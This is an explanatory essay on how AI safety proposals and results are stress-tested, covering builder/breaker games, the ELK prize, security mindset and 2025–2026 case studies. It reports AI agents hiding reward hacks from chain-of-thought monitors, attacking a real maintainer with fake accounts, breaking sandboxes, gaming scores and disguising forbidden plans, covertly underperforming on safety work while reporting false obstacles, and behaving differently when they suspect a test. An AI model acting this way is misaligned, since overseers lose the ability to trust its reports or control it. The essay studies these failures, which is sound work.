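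To fix this, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that all is well. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the answer wrong in training.

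The breaker answers with a better human simulator that imagines an observer who checks all 100. This simulator passes every training example because the operator can use only weaknesses that people understand. It would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

So the builder uses AI assistants to teach people more. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and safe. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take much less computing than explaining it to people. For example, an AI that predicts how proteins fold could take far less computing to train than one that can also explain why. Within a realistic computing budget, the vault's AI would still have information that people lacked.

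Better labels don't seem to be enough, so the builder turns to how the reporter works. The predictor calculates that a robber takes the diamond before it calculates what the camera will show afterwards. A penalty for reading the later calculations should therefore favour the honest reporter. But a careful robber might disable the camera first and decide later whether to steal. The predictor can then calculate what people will believe before it calculates whether the diamond is taken, so the dishonest reporter can answer from earlier calculations than the honest one.

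The report goes through several more repairs and finds that none works in every case, though some make dishonesty harder. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem was solvable in the worst case.

### What 197 proposals ran into

The Alignment Research Center then invited the public to be builders. Under the rules in its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), an entry could win at least $5,000 without solving the problem if it survived every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. An especially promising new idea could win up to $50,000. The rules listed nine awkward features that a test case might have, such as a predictor of any size, or tampering that no later action would reveal.

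The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people sent 30 distinct proposals in the first round, and eight of those people shared $70,000. By the end, the center had received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, and nobody received $50,000.

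The table shows some of the main ideas and the replies that the center gave as breaker.

| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could get round it |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what really happens | Use the predictor's internal state as a random number, and choose any story that fits the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI do a task | Pass information in code, for instance through the choice of words or through details that people can't check |
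| Require similar answers in similar situations | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | It may take less information to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | When the predictor adds a new way of forecasting, copying human beliefs may be the easiest way to handle it |

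The second idea was the most popular, proposed by 16 of the winning people or teams. Simple codes could defeat the weaker versions, which got only honourable mentions. Winning versions limited the wording or checked answers against one another, so the breaker had to assume that the reporter could hide its code somewhere less obvious.

Most of these failures follow a strategy the contest rules recommended to breakers, which is to assume the AI does exactly what the training rewards. If the reward depends on people's judgement, the breaker describes an AI that predicts that judgement. The researcher with the approval-trained model has this problem.

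The organisers were surprised by how many people sent ideas that the center had already considered. The 197 entries therefore represented far fewer than 197 independent attempts, which makes their failure weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable. The judges also admitted to "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards. The breaker didn't always win clearly, either. One proposal compressed the predictor's information before the reporter received it, and the center wasn't sure that its counterexample was computationally possible.

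### Using the exercise in a team

Researchers may resent a colleague whose job is to break their work. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski suggests treating the exercise as a cooperative game, because both players want a plan that works. The breaker is responsible for not accepting a bad plan, and the builder for not dismissing a good one. Demski wants breakers to look for objections that rule out a whole family of proposals. If a breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, the builder can take encouragement, since a hopeless plan should have a simpler flaw.

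Demski also proposes a rough measure of a plan's robustness, a margin equal to the number of assumptions that can fail while at least one argument for the plan still holds. Suppose a plan rests on three assumptions and has three arguments, each using a different pair. If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds, so the margin is one. A plan with only one argument has a margin of zero, however convincing that argument is. Demski warns that authors can inflate the margin by counting weak arguments.

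Lauro Langosco adapted the exercise for people learning to judge AI safety plans, and ran a version as a workshop. Participants write a plausible story of how humanity avoids disaster from advanced AI, make it more concrete until they find a serious flaw, repair it, and start again. One example is a plan to build an AI that only makes predictions and never acts. The flaw is that six months later, a less careful company might build an AI that does act. The repair is to ask the predicting AI which research projects would be catastrophic and how to persuade people to stop them. The exercise resembles a premortem, except that participants must then repair the plan and attack the new version. A breaker who runs out of ideas can imagine how a clever human would escape the proposed controls, and then imagine ten copies of that human working at ten times the speed.

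A simpler method comes from software development, where teams often describe a new feature with a "user story", a short account of what a customer will do with it. *Security Mindset*, whose author had attacked and defended software professionally since 2000, describes asking teams to add at least three "abuser stories" to each user story. For an online shop, a developer might ask what happens if someone orders 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, pays minus $100 in the hope of a refund, or types program code into the order details.

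A quota of three attacks makes it harder to stop without finding any, but people can still stop once they reach three. The author warns alignment researchers against this, and found it difficult to teach most engineers the security mindset. Having one or two "champions" on a team helped more.

Collecting examples can also become a substitute for solving the problem. Every year, the same author told a client about a kind of flaw that let attackers run their own code on the client's web pages, and the client blocked the latest example with a more complicated filter. The proper fix was to convert user input into harmless text before displaying it. Still, the author recommends keeping long lists of failures, because the software industry needed many examples before it understood that fix. The center's list of nine features could serve the same purpose if someone finds a design that handles all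 nine for the same reason.

### Should an unlikely failure count?

Christiano and colleagues let the breaker use any case that is logically and physically possible, "regardless of how likely that is". They fear that a method that works on today's AI could fail with little warning soon after AI passes human ability. They also find extreme cases quicker to think about, and say they can test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to build one.

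Many people object that real neural networks don't resemble the simple systems in these stories. Christiano replies that a messy AI will probably still do some of the things the simple ones do, and that no alignment scheme he has seen relies on messiness to work. If a scheme fails in the simple case, its proponents therefore need a reason to expect it to succeed in the complicated one.

TurnTrout, a commenter under Demski's post, makes the stronger objection that breakers keep adding speculative dangers, and that builders who try to address them all end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In TurnTrout's example, developers take an AI that has learned by imitating people and reward it for approaching diamonds. A breaker will say that the AI might learn to care about the reward itself. Many researchers then conclude that ordinary reward-based training can't work. TurnTrout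 would rather run experiments to find out which training conditions make an AI care about the reward.

Demski answered that the game allows a builder to argue that a danger is improbable, or to test it. If the builder's argument needs at least one of ten coins to land heads, the breaker can fairly object that all ten might land tails, which happens about once in 1,000 times. With billions of coins, the same objection is worthless. TurnTrout accepted that the complaint was about how people had played the game, not about its rules. They still disagreed about how much researchers can learn about far more capable networks from experiments on current ones, and Demski admitted to a bias against relying on such experiments.

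Demski adds that one improbable counterexample may be a sign of many more. If a proposal has 50 independent ways to fail, each with a 1% chance, it has a 39% chance of failing somehow. Yudkowsky makes a related point about companies that sent automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Someone eventually registered it and began receiving the replies, some of which contained bank statements. Even if a programmer thought such an attack unlikely, imagining it would show that the belief "replies go nowhere" was unsupported, and dropping the belief is easier than estimating the risk.

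That reasoning works best when a safer design is easy to adopt, as it was for the emails. When removing an assumption would mean giving up the most promising approach, it matters a great deal how likely the assumption is to be true. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris says there are several reasons to assume the worst, and people reason badly when they confuse them. An extreme case can be useful for research without being a good reason to reject a scheme. A builder faced with a strange counterexample should at least state the assumption that rules it out. The counterexample is a reason to reject the proposal only if that assumption is doubtful enough, given the harm if it is false.

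### When the breaker finds nothing

A breaker may run out of ideas while the proposal still has flaws, so the value of surviving the exercise depends on how often breakers find the flaws that exist. Nobody has measured this. For ciphers, researchers can compare the results with a record of later breaks, but no such record exists for future AI systems.

At best, Christiano hopes for convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible failure story, followed by a lot of experimental work. He doesn't expect a proof of safety. A commenter asked how this compares with Yudkowsky's standard, which requires a written argument whose premises are concrete, neutral and very likely to be true. Christiano called that a more distant stopping point and expected experiments to replace much of the theory before it was reached.

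Finding a flaw doesn't settle what to do next, either. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano when a failure story is convincing enough to justify looking for a new method. Shah mentioned iterated amplification, a plan to help people supervise AI by giving them AI assistants. Early critics had asked how people who each knew only one language could supervise translation between two. Christiano replied that he sets a low bar and treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He also said that he had probably always been able to tell a story about how amplification might fail, yet until mid-2017 he thought it might work without many big changes. That may have been reasonable, since an idea with known problems can still be the best one available. But the exercise left the decision to his judgement, which motivated stopping can still affect.

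The Alignment Research Center's later work, which it hopes will explain the behaviour of neural networks well enough to detect deception, has gone through a similar exchange. Its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there. Matolcsi pointed out that some facts have no deeper explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If researchers accept such facts without explanation, they need a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" in the same way, because the good behaviour could be deceptive.

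In 2026 a researcher at the center replied that the plan had changed. The center now intends to explain everything a network computes, and to accept unexplained facts only about the data from outside. This removes the dividing line Matolcsi attacked. It also makes the plan more ambitious, so the researcher expects it to succeed or fail sooner.

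## How do AI safety researchers test their own results?

AI safety researchers test their own results mainly by measuring the same thing in a second way or by asking someone else to look for what they missed. In most of the published cases below, the extra check made a reassuring result look weaker. But laboratories choose which checks to publish, so these cases can't show how often researchers test their own results this way, or how often the tests find a problem.

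### Less talk of cheating, more cheating

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs of misbehaviour. One kind of misbehaviour is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A coding model might rewrite the tests so that its faulty program passes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that Google did not use for any product. A penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, so training punished the model for writing about its shortcuts. Words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run.

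Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less. Google also examined the solutions and found that features associated with hacks had become 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks also became 26% more common, the number it never mentioned roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

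Something other than the penalty might have made the model mention hacks less often, so Google looked at a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from one pair of runs. Google's check could also have missed some hacks, because it could detect an unmentioned hack only if the hack was evident from the solution.

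The newsletter writer thezvi says in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors. The researcher with the approval-trained model also needs a measurement that doesn't depend on her raters.

### Did the model think it was attacking a real person?

In July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through tasks by themselves) had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. One agent, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

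AISI had reasons to think the test had caused the behaviour. It had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that it had also set up the tasks wrongly, so they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The most comforting explanation was that Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for a character in an exercise, since a model that attacks imaginary people might not attack real ones.

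In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), researchers at AISI tested whether the model had attacked only because it thought its target was imaginary. They replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If the explanation were right, the model should have attacked less often, but the attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

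That makes the comforting explanation much less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that suspects a test may treat "this is a real person" as part of the test. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

The investigation also exposed an assumption in AISI's safety reasoning. The testers had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access to a system). AISI said it hadn't been clear before the incident that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In effect, the testers had relied on the models' alignment, which they should have been testing. An instruction would have made the agents less likely to attack strangers. Cutting off the open internet would have protected strangers even if the agents ignored the instruction,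 but it would also have made the test less realistic.

### A result that was better, but not good

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had to correct its interpretation of a result even though it had tested its system adversarially from the start. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes the project. The researchers built a filter for a model that continues stories. The filter had to reject any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. Such continuations were a harmless stand-in for a catastrophic mistake by a more powerful AI. Contractors tried to write injuries that the filter would miss, and the researchers trained the filter on the ones that got through.

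The training raised the average time contractors needed to find a new failure from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Redwood announced the work in an optimistic post, then added a note saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results.

The researchers ran a good adversarial check, but they compared the result with their starting point instead of their goal. The project was meant to show how to build something that almost never fails, and a contractor could still beat the filter in less than an hour. The same doubling that looks impressive beside the original filter therefore falls short of that goal.

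### Hiding a flaw for colleagues to find

Researchers can measure how well they find flaws by planting one. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One team trained a model to give whatever answers reward models would score highly, whether or not users wanted them. Reward models are programs that grade answers during training, and these supposedly had odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. The team also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

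Four other teams, who didn't know the model's hidden objective, then had three days to investigate. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

The game was the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends, and it suggests that auditors' access may matter a great deal. If Anthropic had used only the fourth team, it might have concluded that the model was harmless.

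Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and the game was easier than a real audit in at least two ways. The teams knew there was something to find, so they had little temptation to stop after a day of ordinary answers. The team that planted the objective had also trained the model on documents describing the reward models' supposed preferences, which gave the auditors something to search for, while an objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

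### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave well in a test because it is safe or because it has recognised the test. Researchers at Anthropic faced this problem in November 2026, when they assessed Claude Mythos 5.2. They put it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, and watched whether it used passwords or files from outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used them in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

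Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But the model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a separate AISI test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered 96% of the time that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The running example shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that a model has a 60% chance of a serious flaw, and that an adversarial test exposes the flaw 70% of the time if the model thinks the situation is real. Now suppose that a flawed model recognises the test 96% of the time, and always behaves well when it does. The test's detection rate drops from 70% to 2.8%, and a pass lowers the chance of a flaw only from 60% to 59%. If the model's suspicions don't affect its behaviour, a pass looks the same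 to the tester but lowers the chance to 31%.

These assumptions are extreme, since considering that something might be a test is different from being sure of it. In the sandbox, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, but voiced suspicion less often. This is some evidence against the gloomier reading because it suggests that a model can get a low score without constantly remarking on the test, though Opus 5.5 may have had suspicions that it didn't write down.

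Researchers can learn more by changing what the model believes. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied a training method that taught models to read and reason about a set of principles before acting. OpenAI measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, covert actions fell about 30-fold, but some serious failures remained, and the models often realised that someone was testing their alignment.

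Because a 30-fold fall in covert actions would normally be very reassuring, the researchers checked the result by altering how strongly the models' reasoning reflected awareness of a test. Covert actions fell when they increased this awareness and rose when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test, and it might not carry over to situations they believe are real.

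This problem appears to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The news site Transformer had already raised the concern that GPT-6 Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also showed much more test awareness than its predecessors, though thezvi found mixed evidence on how much this affected its results.

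Failed tests are easier to interpret than passed ones. A model has little reason to fake bad behaviour, so a failure usually reveals something about the model whether or not it suspected it was being tested. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release, despite a strong commercial motive to accept the model as good enough. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company's own tests had found the model less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. The model would also continue a task without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

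Another remedy is to watch the model do real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that a limited group of staff had begun to use internally. They saw kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single actions. It then restored limited access. However, a failure during real work can do real damage. New tests built from past failures are also a form of ordinary paranoia, because they catch the kinds of failure that have already happened.

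### Critics from outside

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic explained that no single team can explore all the choices involved in designing a scenario to provoke misbehaviour, and OpenAI hoped the exchange would reveal gaps it might otherwise miss. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own models in simulated scenarios. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly their willingness to help people who wanted to misuse them.

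The two companies are commercial rivals, so each had a motive to look hard for faults in the other's models. But each tested the other's through a public API, which is roughly the access the unsuccessful team had in the auditing game.

Other critics examine a laboratory's written argument. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. So did an internal Anthropic team that stress-tests such claims. Both accepted Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk, but they questioned parts of the evidence and reasoning and suggested improvements for later reports. These criticisms were more useful than the agreement because they gave readers a better idea of which parts of the argument were weak.

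A critic can also find a pattern that the authors didn't point out. In its risk report on Claude Mythos, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward function, the part of training that scores a model's output, access to about 8% of the model's chains of thought. The same kind of exposure made Google's model mention its hacks less. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

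Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* connected this error to an earlier one, which had exposed a much smaller number of chains of thought near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the earlier error. Each mistake might look like bad luck on its own, but together they are evidence that the process was faulty. Fixing each error as it appears would not correct that process.

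Redwood could make this argument only because Anthropic had disclosed the errors, and it praised Anthropic for doing so. Critics have less to examine when a company publishes less. Thezvi had this problem with Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, which is 217 pages long but often gives scores without enough information to interpret them. Google also compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, always choosing a comparison that Argon won, and readers who notice this still can't supply the missing results.

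### Can AI be the missing critic?

Good critics are scarce, and AI could make some of their work much cheaper. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to automate part of alignment research. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the study received $150 an hour.

Each AI researcher was an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Five worked in parallel on one known fault in a small language model, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For up to 48 hours, they read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and compared scores. The agents covered ten faults in all, each with three to five benchmarks (standard tests) to improve on.

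An agent that tries many methods and keeps the best will find some that look good by luck or that suit only those benchmarks. Chen and colleagues therefore added several checks:

- They kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults.
- They had another AI model invent new scenarios and hold conversations of up to five turns with the trained models. The chosen methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison.
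- They tried the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements persisted.
- They made each agent write down its method before seeing the result, so that it could not invent a different rationale afterwards.

The hidden benchmarks could detect improvements that did not generalise, as they did when agents trained against only one benchmark. This makes the passes in the main experiment more convincing than they would be if everything had passed.

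The check on general ability was much weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's on at least one ability test. With their sample sizes, a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. A reader who sees only that every chosen method passed would probably overestimate how well the methods preserved ability.

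Chen and colleagues do not treat the human and AI results as directly comparable. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on every one. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts.

Some of the agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", so another run was worthwhile. Lazzarini did much the same with his toothpicks. Other agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewing proposals would not recognize it. Chen and colleagues did not select any of the flagged methods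 as a final result.

These 39 are only the cases the monitor caught. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or learn to exploit the hidden tests.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on alignment, close to the finished model's 72%. This time Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score in the invented conversations, which had served as an independent check in the main study, so the 65% is weaker evidence of safety than a similar score in that study would have been.

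In all these experiments, the agents did the builder's work, but people had already done much of the breaker's work by deciding which faults mattered and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues note that an agent has no target to work toward when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Alignment researchers most need a critic for faults of this kind.

### A critic that holds back

An AI critic might also underperform without telling anyone. OpenAI found this in GPT-6 Astra and described it in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had noticed the model adding needless steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher using Astra to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly after switching to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

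To test the easy explanation, that safety research is hard, OpenAI built pairs of technically identical coding tasks. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

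OpenAI then removed different kinds of run to see what accounted for the gap of six percentage points.

| Runs included | Gap |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs where the model wrote that it would secretly hold back | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs where its reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

A monitor that looked only for a written decision to hold back would have missed nearly all of the problem, and OpenAI's monitors did miss most of it. The last row suggests that ethical doubts were related to the poor work, but it doesn't prove that they caused it. The gap grew by half when OpenAI told Astra to be careful.

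The researchers found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as part of a plan. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes a simpler explanation from Marcus Williams, that the model finds these tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Some of its doubts were understandable, since one task was to train a model to evade monitoring. But if it had refused openly, the researcher would at least have known that the work still needed doing.

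This matters most when the AI's job is to break something. If Astra quietly gives up on an attack and reports that it hit a technical obstacle, the defence looks stronger than it is. Suppose the adversarial check in the running example lost effectiveness in the same proportion as Astra's work, which fell from 16 to 10. Its detection rate would fall from 70% to about 44%. A pass would then leave a 46% chance of a flaw, but a researcher unaware of the drop would still assume 31%. The true loss could be larger or smaller, because a coding checklist doesn't measure how well an AI finds flaws in a proposal.

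A clean result for one model doesn't guarantee the same result for the next. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. In Astra, OpenAI found that the gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and then grew.

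### Asking a chatbot for its opinion

Most researchers who want an AI critic will paste a proposal into a chatbot and ask for feedback rather than build an elaborate system. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues studied this kind of request in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They asked AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, and varied what the user said about them. The assistants commented more favourably when users said they liked a piece or had written it, and less favourably when users said they disliked it or had not written it.

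This is evidence that chatbots can overpraise a user's work, but it doesn't show how much they overpraise research proposals. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

If the effect does carry over, a hopeful researcher would get encouragement, and a critic who disliked the same proposal would get objections. Both could stop there, believing they had asked for a second opinion. The researcher with the approval-trained model could reduce the problem by presenting her proposal as a stranger's and keeping her opinion of it to herself. To test whether the chatbot is useful as a critic, she could add a serious flaw to a copy of the proposal, show the chatbot each version in a separate conversation, and see whether its comments differ.

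## Does training an AI resemble defending against an attacker?

Training an AI resembles defending against an attacker in one respect. An attacker searches for inputs that get past a defence, and training searches for versions of a model that score well, including some that do so for the wrong reasons. But training has no opponent who studies the developers' methods and adapts to them. In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who then put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, argued that this difference makes intuitions from computer security a poor guide to alignment.

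### The missing opponent

Pope compares two methods that each work 99% of the time. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks on a computer system will soon stop hardly any, because attackers notice which ones get through and switch to those. A training method that produces an AI with good values 99 times in 100 doesn't lose effectiveness this way, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat the methods developers have used. Pope therefore considers such a method very close to a full solution. He would close the remaining gap by training several models, having them check one another, and searching for inputs on which they disagree.

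Pope accepts that users will attack a finished model, but the ChatGPT of 2023 wasn't trying to get around its own rules. He also doesn't think that good values require resistance to every attack. Anyone, however moral, would act badly under enough pain, hunger or exhaustion, and that doesn't make everyone immoral. He thinks what matters is whether people steer away from such situations. In his view, it would be far easier to build an AI that avoids whatever would corrupt it than one that nothing could corrupt.

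Parents already instil values in children, and Pope finds it absurd to imagine them using a security mindset to do it. He invents a manual called *The Security Mindset and Parenting*, about how to prove that a child will have exactly the goals its parents intend. He also thinks machine learning is too strange for analogies with older kinds of engineering. Researchers can often swap components of a neural network without breaking it, while a rocket would probably fail if engineers swapped its parts.

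Pope's last point is that few attacks on alignment proposals clearly show that they fail, as Dai also found. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training AI systems to recognise human happiness in faces and voices, and rewarding them when people are happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with "tiny molecular smiley-faces". Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he denies that this objection shows it would fail. The objection assumes that an AI trained with a reward will try to get as much of that reward as it can. Pope thinks rewards shape how an AI thinks but don't necessarily become its goal.

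Another apparent break looked weaker after a second experiment. Some researchers feared "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that take over a search process. Someone produced a demon in an artificial example with 16 dimensions. Another person raised the number to 1,000, still far fewer than in a real network, and got very different results, which weakly suggested that extra dimensions make demons less likely.

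### A search without an enemy

Yudkowsky had addressed the lack of an opponent six years earlier, in the dialogue that MIRI published. His security professional says that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". The example is a program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, that is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10²³⁰⁰.

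The program is safe if its inputs arrive at random. If it had received a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁶, and the chance that even one was bad would be less than one in 10²²⁷³.

In the best case for a search with feedback, each test rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so about 7,640 tests would narrow 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs down to the 10¹⁰⁰ bad ones. At a billion tests per second, this takes less than a hundred-thousandth of a second. Real searches get much poorer feedback, but they can still find inputs that random testing never would.

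Any process that keeps whatever brings it closer to a bad input can do the search, even with no enemy behind it. Image classifiers usually still work when random specks are added to a picture but fail when a search has chosen the specks, which is why Carlini uses attackers to estimate their worst case. The same distinction weakens Pope's point about swapping components, because a network that still works after arbitrary changes may fail after selected ones.

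Training is a search with feedback too, because it strengthens whatever scored well. Suppose a developer uses Pope's 99% method to train 100 models and releases the one with the highest score. If misaligned models score no better than the others, the chance of releasing one is 1%. If any misaligned model would outscore all the aligned ones, the chance is 63%, which is the chance that at least one of the 100 is misaligned (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In the second case, the method still works 99% of the time and nobody has attacked it, but the developer has chosen a model using a score that favours misaligned ones.

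Cross-checking between models would help if they failed for different reasons, but models that all learned from the same misleading reward might miss the same errors. In a similar mistake that Yudkowsky describes, an amateur applies twenty home-made ciphers one after another, trusting that they can't all be breakable, and an intern cracks them all in an afternoon.

### When the AI does the searching

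Some readers told Pope that AI differs from other engineering because the system can "think back". A misaligned AI could look for gaps in its developers' tests. Pope agreed that developers would then face an adversary and that security mindset would be appropriate. But he said this would happen after alignment had already failed, and that the misaligned AI "does not reach out from the space of possible failures" to sabotage the research that would prevent it.

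One reader agreed that the training process is neutral but still thought developers needed security mindset, because developers choose the rewards and training examples, and training then searches for a program that does well on them. Before rewarding something, the reader argued, developers should ask whether they really want an AI that is very good at getting it. The reader expected most choices to produce a misaligned AI. Pope is more hopeful because developers now start with models already trained on huge amounts of text, which helps the models generalise sensibly from a few examples of what people want.

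Yudkowsky says developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, and that adding defences to make it fail is the wrong remedy. Pope likewise wants training methods that don't create hostile systems in the first place, but the two disagree about how often ordinary training produces such systems.

Pope's answer also treats "before the failure" and "after the failure" as separate stages. But training takes a long time, and a half-trained model may already be adjusting its behaviour to suit whoever is grading it.

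### What training has selected for

A *reward-seeking* model works out what its grader would reward and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model might notice that it could rig a test, work out that the grader would probably catch it, and do the task properly. That model is reward-seeking but hasn't hacked anything, and it looks the same in an ordinary test as a model with no inclination to cheat.

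To test whether models seek reward, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026) changed what models believed about their graders. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on ability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on fake articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two swapped. If both copies tend to do what they think the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

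Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler but less reliable, because models sometimes recognised this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it could finish the job only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of promise-breaking:

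| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
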